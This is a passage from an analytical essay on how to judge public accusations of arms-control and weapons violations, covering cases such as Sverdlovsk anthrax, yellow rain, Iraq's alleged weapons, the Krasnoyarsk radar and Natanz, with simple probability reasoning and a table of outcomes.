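Better evidence came out after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russian pathologists had kept notes and tissue from the autopsies. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported their finding that the dead had inhaled the spores. Meselson and other scientists also visited the city in June 1992 and August 1993.

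Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, had to reconstruct the outbreak without hospital records because the KGB had confiscated them. They had an official list of 68 people who died, which the Russian government had used to compensate families. They interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, along with nine survivors or their relatives, and checked gravestones and the notes from 42 autopsies. Then they mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the week of 2 April 1979. Sixty of them had probably been in a strip about four kilometres long, running from the military microbiology facility to the southern edge of the city.

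Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April, which helped to date the release. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Airport weather records showed that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and fewer than 2% of reports for the rest of the month gave that direction. Livestock died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres from the facility. Bad meat could have caused a cluster of cases in the city, but it would not explain why the cases lined up with the wind.

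This was overwhelming evidence of an airborne leak from a military site. It didn't show what the site was for, and officials there said they had been developing a vaccine. Russian admissions in 1992 resolved most of that uncertainty. In May, a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause, although the head of his disarmament committee then expressed doubt. Russia also acknowledged that the Soviet Union had continued an offensive germ-weapons programme after joining the convention that banned it.

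Later genetic work adds a little evidence. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* reports that the Sverdlovsk strain is consistent with claims about Anthrax 836, a Soviet weapons strain that came from a rodent in the city of Kirov. But the Sverdlovsk strain belongs to a large group found across Europe and Asia, so many natural strains would also be consistent with those claims.

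The American accusation was correct, although some of the early stories behind it were wrong. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the outbreak to a clogged exhaust filter that workers removed and failed to replace, with no explosion. Possev's figure of a thousand deaths was far too high. The Soviet physicians gave almost exactly the right number of deaths but the wrong cause, so the accuracy of their details was a poor guide to whether their story was true.

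### Yellow rain in South-East Asia

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in South-East Asia. His government blamed the Soviet Union and its allies in Vietnam and Laos. Hmong refugees from Laos, many of whose families had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain and left people sick or dead. Haig's physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, on which a University of Minnesota laboratory had found three trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce. In March 1982 the State Department attributed more than 10,000 deaths to chemical and toxin attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan.

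Government scientists in Britain and Australia soon examined samples of the yellow spots under the microscope and found that they were mostly pollen, which cast doubt on the charge. American officials suggested that the attackers had added pollen to carry the poison into people's lungs.

Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, examined the pollen grains with Meselson. The grains came from local plants that bees visit and had lost their protein, as pollen does when a bee digests it. In March 1984 Meselson went to Thailand with Thomas Seeley, an expert on bee behaviour, and Pongthep Akratanakul, a Thai entomologist. They found that colonies of wild honeybees fly out together to defecate, and a shower of yellow droppings fell on the three men from bees too high to see easily. When they showed spotted leaves to Hmong refugees, some identified the spots as the poison.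 Chinese scientists had already investigated a yellow rain in Jiangsu province in 1976 and traced it to bees.

Finding bee droppings didn't rule out poison on some of the leaves, so the chemical tests mattered too. The British laboratory at Porton Down and the US Army's own laboratory tested many further samples and did not confirm the toxins. An American team that re-interviewed refugees in Thailand from 1983 found that some accounts had changed and others rested on hearsay. A UN expert group, which had no access to the places in Laos where the attacks had supposedly happened, reported in 1982 that it could neither prove nor dismiss the allegations.

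The American government never withdrew the charge, which still has defenders. They point out that bee droppings explain the spots but not the deaths, or why thousands of refugees fled. Two American university laboratories had also reported toxins, some of them in blood or tissue from alleged victims. In 2007 Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed a large body of declassified documents and concluded that the evidence strongly supported some use of chemical or biological weapons, though they thought a definitive judgement impossible.

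The defenders have a point about the deaths, but it supports a different accusation. War, hunger and disease killed many Hmong, and an army might have sprayed them with riot-control gas or some other chemical. A trace of trichothecenes in someone's blood need not come from a weapon, because moulds can also produce these toxins in stored food. Haig made the much more specific claim that particular toxins had been identified on material from an attack, and other laboratories could not reproduce that kind of result. It is fair to say that his charge failed, but some narrower charge about chemicals remains possible.

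### Why reputation could not separate the two cases

Judged by the accuser alone, the Sverdlovsk and yellow rain charges were almost equally credible. In both cases Washington accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had the same interest in embarrassing its rival. A reader who relied on Washington's reputation would have believed both charges or neither. The sceptics' reputation was no better guide, since Meselson was right that yellow rain was bee faeces but had found the false Soviet explanation for Sverdlovsk plausible.

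Investigators could test the rival explanations by looking for evidence that each predicted differently. At Sverdlovsk, contaminated meat should have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, while a leak should have struck those downwind on one particular day. In the yellow rain case, a toxin attack should have left poison on most of the spots, while bees should have left digested pollen from nearby flowers, including in places that no aircraft had visited. Neither test required access to American secrets, but both required samples or witnesses that the accuser did not control, and getting them took thirteen years for Sverdlovsk.

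Until such evidence exists, the calculation gives a starting probability. A reader who arrives at 75% should expect to be wrong about one in four such accusations, and should keep looking for a fact that would distinguish between the explanations.

### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

The case against Iraq reasonably began from a high prior. Saddam Hussein's army had used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s. His government had hidden a nuclear programme before 1991 and denied a germ-weapons programme until 1995. UN inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and did not return for almost four years.

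In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme, and experts at the Department of Energy thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were better suited to rockets than to enriching uranium. These dissents were useful because the Energy Department knew more about centrifuges than any other part of the government.

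Much of the case that Iraq had germ weapons came from an Iraqi engineer who had reached Germany in 1999 and whom intelligence agencies called Curveball. He told German officers that Iraq had built mobile laboratories to produce germs. The Germans passed on what he said but would not let the Americans question him properly. The American Defense Intelligence Agency circulated about a hundred reports from him. In 2011 he told The Guardian that he had made the story up.

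On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and cited four human sources for the mobile laboratories. One was Curveball, another was an Iraqi defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already marked as a fabricator, and the other two added little. The agency's warning about the defector never reached the people preparing the speech.

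UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since late November. By mid-March they had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. They found some empty chemical warheads and missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began to destroy the missiles under supervision. They found no mobile germ laboratories. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carried out its own nuclear inspections, reported on 7 March that there was no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about uranium purchases from Niger were forgeries. Hans Blix, who led the other inspectors, said that Iraq had still not accounted for old stocks and that he needed months more. The invasion began on 20 March.

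The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country with no government to obstruct it. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, ended its nuclear programme that year and kept no militarily significant stockpile. Some corroded shells from before 1991 did turn up. Saddam had wanted to keep the knowledge needed to restart his weapons programmes, and he had let Iran believe that he might still have banned weapons.

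### How the case against Iraq went wrong

In 2004, the US Senate's intelligence committee reported that most of the main judgements in the 2002 US intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes were overstated or lacked support. A presidential commission said in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements on Iraqi weapons. In Britain, the Butler review of 2004 criticised a government dossier for claiming that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes, and the Chilcot inquiry found in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

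One of the errors was to treat multiple reports as if each came from a different source. Suppose an analyst starts at odds of 1 to 4 that an accusation is true and receives four reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the odds become 64 to 1, a probability above 98%. If all four repeat one informant's claim, they count as a single report, and the odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. Secrecy makes this mistake more likely because agencies disguise their informants even from one another, so two descriptions of the same informant can seem to refer to different people.

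Analysts also took concealment as a sign of guilt. Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not later prove they were gone. Powell played recordings in which officers discussed clearing sites before inspectors came. The officers might have been hiding weapons, or making sure that nothing forbidden remained from the 1980s. If a guilty government would behave like this 90% of the time and an innocent but secretive one 60% of the time, the behaviour multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.5. The KGB was hiding the truth when it took the hospital records in Sverdlovsk, but it took records in many other circumstances too.

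The empty searches should have lowered confidence that the weapons existed. Suppose somebody is 80% sure that weapons exist, and thinks that each search of a suspected site has a 40% chance of finding them if they do. Each failed search then multiplies the odds by 0.6, and after five the probability has dropped to about 24%. This assumes the searches are independent, which they would not be if bad intelligence had sent every team to the wrong sort of place. An accuser may answer that the weapons are too well hidden to find, which is a legitimate argument if it expected little from the searches at the start. But an accuser that would have treated a discovery as proof cannot dismiss five failures. American officials had done something similar when they explained the pollen in yellow rain as a clever additive. They took a finding that should have lowered their confidence and treated it as part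 of the plot.

The role of political demand is harder to establish. In *First an Inch, then a Mile*, an Israeli study of public intelligence disclosures, Riemer (2020) says that the politicians' effort to win support for the Iraq war led to the "destruction of intelligence work". The Senate committee and the presidential commission found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts into changing their judgements, though the commission also thought the atmosphere had discouraged doubt. These findings are compatible, because ministers can skew an estimate without ordering anyone to alter it if they keep requesting material on one side and nobody asks for the best case on the other. Riemer warns more generally that when agencies win praise for public disclosures, their senior officials may start producing information that suits them.

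After such a mistake, an accuser is less likely to be believed even when it is right. Nilsson traces two decades of damage to the credibility of American intelligence after Iraq, partly repaired only when its warnings about Ukraine came true. In terms of the calculation, foreign governments learned from Iraq to assign a higher probability to Washington accusing an innocent state. That correction was sensible, but a reader can take it too far, because an agency that was wrong about Iraqi weapons after four years without inspectors may still be reliable about troops it can photograph.

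### Experiments on audiences

Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, tested how people respond to public accusations. They surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey in October 2024. All of them read that Russia had invaded Ukraine. One randomly chosen group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and another read that the International Criminal Court had made the same accusation. Everyone then estimated, on a 100-point scale, how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes.

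Overall, the American accusation slightly lowered belief in Russian guilt, and the court's accusation made almost no difference. Among people who distrusted the United States, belief fell by 4.4 points if they had previously thought Russia guilty and by 3.2 points if they had not. Among those who trusted the United States, belief hardly moved. The court's accusation raised belief by 2.8 points among people who trusted the court and had doubted Russia's guilt, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The accusations also lowered trust in the United States by about 1.5 points and raised trust in the court by about 1.8.

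Chaudoin and Lim explain such results with a model close to the calculation above. In it, a person multiplies the prior odds by the number of times the source has been right divided by the number of times it has been wrong. A source that is right three times in four triples the odds, and one that is right once in four cuts them to a third. The model also predicts that people will trust a source more after it says what they already believed, so one accusation can make two readers disagree more about whether to trust the accuser.

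The model seems to discount a merely biased accuser too heavily. If a government would accuse its rival whatever the facts, its accusation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change belief. The accusation would be evidence of innocence only if the government accused innocent rivals more often than guilty ones, which would be strange even for a dishonest government. Some of the people whose belief fell may have been expressing dislike of Washington rather than drawing an inference about Russia. The changes were also small, and the accusation was a single sentence about a war that respondents already knew of. An accusation about a secret laboratory might change beliefs more, because people start with weaker opinions about it.

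Secrecy itself can make information more persuasive. *The Secrecy Heuristic*, by Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd, describes three experiments on foreign policy decisions. In one, participants rated government documents higher in quality when the documents were supposedly secret. The average ratings were 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11, according to Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*. The gap is modest. A commenter, Dick Heuer, also raised a good objection to calling it a bias, which is that secret reports may be more accurate than newspaper stories, in which case people are right to prefer them. The experiments show that the label alone raises the rating, but not how large an increase would be justified.

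Anonymity may have a similar effect. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, in which messages from unnamed officials increased support for a government's covert action more than attributable messages did. It suggests that people took the anonymous message as a hint that the operation had succeeded. Supporting a drone strike differs from believing an accusation, but readers of anonymous briefings may likewise give extra credit to officials who have less to lose by being wrong.

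### Questions to ask of an accusation

- What exactly would have to be true? Write the charge down when it first appears, with its place, date and method. If the accuser later defends a vaguer version, the original has probably failed.
- How often would this accuser make this charge against somebody innocent? Its motives matter, and so does what it would lose if somebody proved it wrong. An offer to let outsiders check is worth more than a confident tone.
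- How many separate people or instruments does the evidence come from? Allied governments and newspapers count only if they have something of their own.
- Which specialists inside the accuser's government disagree, and about what? A dissent from the people who know the technology best deserves more weight than a show of hands.
- What is the best innocent explanation, and which observation would come out differently under it? If nobody can name one, more evidence of the same kind will not help.
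- Would an innocent party with this history also hide things? For many armies and companies the answer is yes.
- What did the accuser expect to find, and what would make it withdraw? When the American spokesman Ned Price met doubts about a Russian plot in Ukraine by suggesting that sceptics could find solace in Russian information, he turned a question about evidence into one about loyalty.
- What does the accuser want done? A probability of 33% may be ample reason to ask for an inspection or point a satellite at a building. It is a poor reason to start a war, and after Iraq it is worth asking whether 75% would be enough.

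## What the accused does next and what accusations achieve

An accuser can convince others that the accusation is true and still change nothing. Fred Iklé (1961), an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, raised this problem in *After Detection* when most writers on disarmament were focused on how to catch violators. He wrote that "what counts are the political and military consequences of a violation," because only these decide whether the violator gains in the end (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

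Suppose a violation is worth G to the violator, the chance that somebody detects it is p, and the response would then cost the violator C. If the violator can keep its gain after detection, cheating pays as long as:

G > p × C

If the gain from cheating is 10 and the penalty for being caught is 8, a violator comes out ahead whether the chance of detection is 50% or 100%. If the penalty rises to 30, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Better satellites raise the chance of detection, but only up to 100%, and a violator that doesn't fear the response will cheat openly.

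Iklé's earlier study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), lists four possible consequences for the violator: world opinion may turn against it, and the injured country may react politically, take military steps to restore the position it would have had without the agreement, or go beyond restoration. Restoration alone is a weak deterrent, since the violator ends up roughly where it would have been with no agreement, perhaps with a head start. To threaten more, the injured country must be ready to pay for extra arms and accept a more dangerous competition.

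Iklé also warned that the accuser's own public might prefer to look away. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study of four sets of violations, recounts that Britain and France, for example, had tired of enforcing the disarmament clauses of the Versailles Treaty by 1927. When Hitler openly renounced the clauses in 1935, the two governments protested and did nothing else. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the think tank that published the study and a severe critic of arms control, says the US government is also usually reluctant to call out breaches because it wants to protect the negotiations.

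### How the accused replies

Most accused governments deny the charge, and outsiders learn very little from the denial. In 1985 the Soviet news agency Tass dismissed a set of nine American accusations as an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*. Moscow later admitted that one of the nine, about the radar near Krasnoyarsk, was true. Moscow also denied the yellow rain charge, and that charge did not hold up. If a guilty government would deny an accusation 95% of the time and an innocent one 99% of the time, a denial should lower an outsider's estimate of the chance of guilt only from 50% to 49%.

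A counter-charge changes the subject and can set up a trade. The Soviets answered the accusation about their Krasnoyarsk radar by pointing to new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, which were outside American territory. The United States said it was only modernising radars that the treaty allowed it to keep. The Soviet complaint was not absurd, but even if valid, it would not have made the Krasnoyarsk radar legal.

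An accused party that owes nobody an explanation, such as a private company, does well to stay silent, as DeepSeek did when it gave Reuters no reply in February 2026. Silence leaves journalists with no statement to check and the accuser with no material for a second story.

Some of the accused stop quietly, as South Africa did at its Kalahari test site in 1977. The Soviet Union did the same over a lesser breach. In December 1987 the United States charged that the Soviets had moved parts of a missile-defence radar system from a test range to Gomel, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow them. Koch and colleagues report that the Soviets had destroyed the parts by February 1990.

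The accused can also invite visitors. How much a visit proves depends on how hard it would be for a guilty government to arrange one. Suppose an innocent government would open a suspected site 30% of the time and a guilty one 5% of the time. Opening the site then cuts the odds of guilt to a sixth, so an observer who had put the probability of guilt at 50% would lower it to 14%. Keeping the site closed would raise that estimate only to 58%, because most innocent governments keep their sites closed too.

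The case of the Soviet test range at Sary Shagan shows that an innocent party might refuse a visit to hide its weakness. In 1985 the Pentagon claimed that the Soviets had two ground-based lasers that could attack satellites. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed in February 1987 to let Americans see the site. Communist Party officials turned him down because their staff had warned that the visitors would soon notice how old the equipment was. When Velikhov brought American scientists there in July 1989, one of them, Frank von Hippel, found that the American claim had been greatly exaggerated and that the lasers were no better than those Western factories could buy.

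### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The best-documented case of an accused state correcting a violation began with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it to stop each other from defending their whole territory against missiles. Either side could have built interceptors in secret and deployed them fairly quickly, but the interceptors would have needed guidance from very large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. These radars take five to seven years to build and are impossible to hide from satellites. The treaty therefore allowed them for early warning only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. It did not restrict radars that tracked objects in space. American negotiators had asked for the right to approve those radars, and then for advance notice of them, but the Soviets had refused both requests.

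The new radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. Its receiver building was about 82 metres tall. American intelligence found it in July 1983, a year or more after construction began, and the discovery soon became public. On 5 August the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) criticised the Reagan administration for its silence. The Americans raised the radar privately in the Standing Consultative Commission a few months later. The Soviet delegates said it was for tracking objects in space, and that nobody could judge its purpose until it was switched on.

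President Reagan made the charge officially on 23 January 1984, in a report to Congress on seven Soviet compliance issues. The report said the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty (summarised in Reagan Library 1984), and the next report, in February 1985, dropped "almost certainly". The Soviet explanation that the radar was for tracking objects in space was weak, because such a radar would tilt its face upwards and this one faced the horizon. Even critics of Reagan's policy rejected that explanation. Outsiders could also check the location, and in April 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly published a commercial satellite photograph that seemed to confirm the charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

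The American government had weaker evidence when it said the radar might be part of a nationwide missile defence. In June 1986 the CIA concluded that the radar's main purpose was to close the last gap in the Soviet early-warning network. Former Soviet officials have since said that a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have been difficult and expensive to build on. Pentagon officials, however, thought the chosen site was ideal for directing interceptors. The CIA's report stayed secret until 2000, so for most of the dispute the public heard the more frightening interpretation but not the CIA's.

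Soviet officials knew that the main charge was right. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party arms expert, wrote in a December 1986 note, which the National Security Archive has published, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. Nine months later Velikhov brought three members of the US Congress to the site, with staff and journalists. The visitors took more than a thousand photographs, found shoddy construction, and concluded that the radar was not meant to direct a missile defence.

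The visitors had impressive access to the radar, but their conclusions were weaker. Some thought a radar for directing interceptors would be underground, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Radar enigma* pointed out that the signals would bounce off the walls of a bunker. The delegation also said that the unfinished radar broke no rule because it was not yet "deployed". The Los Angeles Times' *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* replied that the treaty covered radars under construction. The radar's location and the direction it faced could be learned without a visit. The tour was probably more useful as diplomacy, and the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that it might be a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying so.

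Two years of bargaining followed. In October 1987 Gorbachev offered to halt construction for a year, but the American secretary of state, George Shultz, insisted that the Soviets dismantle the radar. A month later six senior Soviet officials signed a list of further offers, the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. They proposed to freeze work on the radar if the Americans froze work on theirs in Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle its equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. In 1988 Gorbachev offered to turn the site into an international space centre. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the dispute had by then become "very much a matter of 'face'".

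Moscow gave way without conditions in September 1989. On 23 October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls this claim dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed the list of offers two years before. But the claim let him admit the violation while implying that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders. Demolition was slow, and in early 1993 five of the receiver's 19 storeys were still standing.

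Koch and colleagues credit the outcome mainly to American firmness and secondly to Gorbachev. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the timing, because Washington had been firm since 1984 and Moscow moved only in 1989. Firmness does explain why the Soviets demolished the radar when they would have preferred to mothball it.

Penalties seem to have mattered less to Gorbachev than his own need for a treaty cutting long-range weapons. Reagan stopped observing the limits of an unratified arms treaty in 1986, partly in response to Soviet violations in general, but he announced no penalty specifically for the Krasnoyarsk radar. In March 1987 his administration called compliance an "essential prerequisite" for new agreements, but nine months later it signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) describes the radar as an important obstacle to the treaty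 on long-range weapons. Admitting the violation also took away an American argument for building missile defences, as The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed.

The origin of the violation closely fits Iklé's argument. Former Soviet officials said Moscow had expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and treat it as a minor technical breach. In the formula, those expectations correspond to p close to 100% and C close to zero.

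### Inspectors at Natanz

An accusation can also help outsiders gain access to a suspected site. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, held a press conference in Washington and named two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. The group said Natanz was a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published commercial satellite images and identified Natanz more precisely as a plant for enriching uranium with centrifuges.

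Iran acknowledged the plant but said it was for civilian power. It also said that, under the inspection terms it then followed, it did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. This was a respectable legal defence of building the plant. When ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, visited in February 2003, he saw a pilot plant with more than a hundred centrifuges already assembled, and underground halls with room for about 50,000.

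The visit led the inspectors to ask how Iran could have built so many centrifuges without testing any of them on uranium, a question the exiles had not asked. This led them to a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. Iran kept them from taking samples there for months and renovated the building in the meantime, but their swabs still picked up particles of enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium there and that it had imported Chinese uranium in 1991 without reporting it. Both were breaches of its inspection agreement, whatever the truth about the 180 days.

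The exile group's main contribution was to name Natanz publicly, since American intelligence had reportedly been watching the site already. The IAEA could act on the accusation because Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and already accepted inspectors. Iran also had a strong reason to cooperate in 2003, because American troops were invading neighbouring Iraq. Late that year it agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. The accusation had brought inspection, but it did not end the programme. Iran resumed enrichment in 2006, and Natanz was still operating when Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025.

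The success also gave the group more credibility than its later work deserved. In February 2015 it alleged that Iran had a secret enrichment plant in Tehran and showed a photograph of a heavy vault door. Outside researchers found the same picture on the website of an Iranian company that sells safes.

Israel tried something similar in September 2018, when its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed the UN General Assembly photographs of what he called a "secret atomic warehouse" in Tehran. Riemer and Sobelman (2019) write in *Coercive Disclosure* that the publicity may have further motivated the IAEA to inspect the site, where it reportedly found incriminating evidence.

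### Israel's maps of Hezbollah's missile works

In the same speech Netanyahu showed a map of Beirut with three places marked. He said Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed movement, was using them to convert ordinary rockets into precision-guided missiles. No inspector had a right to visit, and Israel was reluctant to bomb them because Hezbollah had threatened to retaliate severely for any attack in Lebanon. Riemer and Sobelman, veterans of Israeli military intelligence, treat the speech as an example of coercive disclosure, the release of secret information to force an opponent to change its behaviour.

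An accuser that publishes a site's location warns the opponent that the site has become a potential target, without explicitly threatening an attack. The opponent may also suspect that an insider is leaking information, which can damage trust in a secretive group. Allies and the opponent's host government hear the accusation too, and can no longer claim ignorance. The accuser can release its material gradually, increasing the pressure until the opponent gives way.

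Israel had been moving towards this practice for years. In 2010 its army published a detailed map of Hezbollah's positions in one Lebanese village, and in 2011 officials gave The Washington Post a map of 950 installations. Some in the defence establishment were appalled, because Hezbollah could now move the published positions before a war. The campaign against the missile works began in 2017, when the head of Israeli military intelligence said Iran was setting up weapons factories in Lebanon. Reports of a possible strike caused a brief war scare. That September the army's chief of staff said there was no precision capability in Lebanon that threatened Israel's strategic assets, but by early 2018 the factories were back in the headlines.

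A senior Israeli military intelligence official told Riemer and Sobelman that Hezbollah emptied the three Beirut sites within days of the 2018 speech and had to look for new ones. This delayed Hezbollah, but it continued the programme. Israel had less success persuading other countries to press Iran and Hezbollah to stop. It kept publishing new information and bombed Hezbollah's missile sites in the autumn 2024 war.

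The evidence for even the short-term success is thin, because it comes from the organisation that ran the campaign. Four days after the speech, the Lebanese foreign minister, Gebran Bassil, took ambassadors on a tour of the area and showed them nothing suspicious. They would have found nothing whether Hezbollah had cleared the sites or the sites had always been innocent. At Krasnoyarsk, by contrast, the Soviets could not have moved the 82-metre-tall building however much warning they had. An accuser that publishes the location of something portable may well disrupt the work, but it also loses its best chance of proving the charge.

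Israel combined disclosure with force in Syria, where it was already bombing regularly. In March 2019 it published faces, maps and surveillance footage of a Hezbollah network near the Golan Heights. Riemer and Sobelman conclude that disclosure is often insufficient by itself and has more potential alongside credible threats. But if the accuser is also using force, it is hard to tell how much the disclosure added.

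Riemer and Sobelman (2023), in *Coercive Disclosure*, extend the argument to Turkey's campaign after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in October 2018. Turkey let other governments hear recordings of the killing, while details steadily reached the press. Saudi Arabia first said that Khashoggi had left the building alive, then that he had died in a fight, and then that the killing was planned. Each time, Saudi officials had to allow for evidence that might come out next. Riemer and Sobelman note that Ankara had still not published the audio by 2023. The pressure changed the Saudi account, but it did not remove Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who, according to American intelligence, approved the operation.

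### Accusations that propose a rule

Accused governments rarely seem ashamed. In *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020), Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis observe that states accused of cyberattacks uniformly deny the charge or decline to comment, and do not change their behaviour. They think this is partly because shaming depends on a rule that everyone already accepts. A government accused of torture will deny the facts or argue about definitions, but it will not defend torture. Many rules about what states may do to one another's computers are still unsettled, so a government accused of a cyberattack has less reason to be ashamed.

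Finnemore and Hollis argue that accusations can still be useful. Other possible victims learn what to defend against. Other possible attackers learn that somebody can identify them, which may deter them even if the accused carries on. An accusation can also serve as an "opening bid" for a new rule, a phrase that Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, quotes from a draft of the article. The accuser implies that nobody should do what it alleges, and other governments accept the idea, reject it or accept it only in some cases. If enough governments make similar accusations for long enough, and come to believe that the law requires the behaviour they demand, the practice can become customary international law.

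The American campaign against Chinese commercial hacking comes closest to this pattern. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing companies' secrets. China called the charges fabricated. But in September 2015, with American sanctions looming, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. That November, eighteen months after the indictment, China and the other members of the G20 group of large economies endorsed the same principle in writing.

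The security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in intrusions by Chinese groups, but it dated the start of the fall to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The indictment might have caused the fall, and so might Xi's reorganisation of the army and his campaign against corruption. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, and they could cite a promise that China had not yet made in 2014.

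Finnemore and Hollis themselves raise a serious objection to the theory, which is that accusers seldom say which law the accused has broken. In October 2018 Britain and the Netherlands accused Russian military intelligence of a series of cyber operations, including against the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Ministers said Russia had disregarded international law, but not which operations had broken which rule. An opening bid this vague gives other governments no definite rule to accept. Accusers are probably often vague on purpose, because their own spies may be breaking the rule they would name.

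The theory is also hard to test. If an accusation has no effect, the theory's defenders can always say that the rule is still forming. They would have a better case if they said in advance what would count as failure, such as ten years of accusations with no government changing its stated view of the law.

False accusations would distort any rule that grew out of them. Writing about cyberattacks, the law professor Eichensehr (2020) proposes that international law should require a government that publicly accuses another to give enough evidence for others to cross-check the charge. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands were resisting such requirements. Their reluctance is understandable, because the duty would force them to choose more often between staying silent and exposing a source. A government that wanted to build a rule against secret AI training by accusing others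 of it would face the same choice.

### The cases side by side

The table sorts cases by what followed the charge, whether or not the charge caused it.

| What followed | Case | Result | Limits and other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accused stopped | Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Moscow withdrew them | A naval blockade, and a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey |
| | South African test site, 1977 | South Africa abandoned the site | Private pressure; the bomb programme continued |
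| | Krasnoyarsk radar, 1984 | Moscow demolished it after 1989 | Gorbachev wanted a new arms treaty |
| Inspectors got in | Natanz, 2002 | Inspectors found undeclared work | Iran already accepted inspection; enrichment later resumed |
| | Iraq, 2002 | Inspectors returned and found no active programmes | The threat of invasion, which came anyway |
| The accused adapted | Hezbollah's missile works, 2018 | Hezbollah reportedly moved them | The programme continued |
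| A new rule | Chinese commercial hacking, 2014 | China accepted a written promise | The threat of sanctions; disputed compliance |
| The accuser left the treaty | Russia's 9M729 missile, 2014 | The treaty ended in 2019 | Washington also worried about Chinese missiles, which the treaty did not cover |
| The accused carried on | Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1980 | The germ-weapons programme continued | Moscow admitted the programme in 1992 |
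| | Russia's invasion plans, 2021–22 | Russia invaded | The warnings undercut its pretexts |
| The charge failed | Yellow rain, 1981 | Independent tests did not support it | Washington never withdrew it |
| A hearing but no finding | Cuban crop pests, 1997; Ukrainian laboratories, 2022 | Member states could not agree | No inspectors went |
| Unresolved | Chinese nuclear test; DeepSeek's chips, both 2026 | Denial; objection to the rule | The evidence is mostly secret |

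This table doesn't give a reliable success rate because its cases are famous, and cases usually become famous by leading to a crisis, a confession or an embarrassment. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their four cases may be a skewed sample, since all involve violations. Only one of the four, Krasnoyarsk, ended in a peaceful correction.

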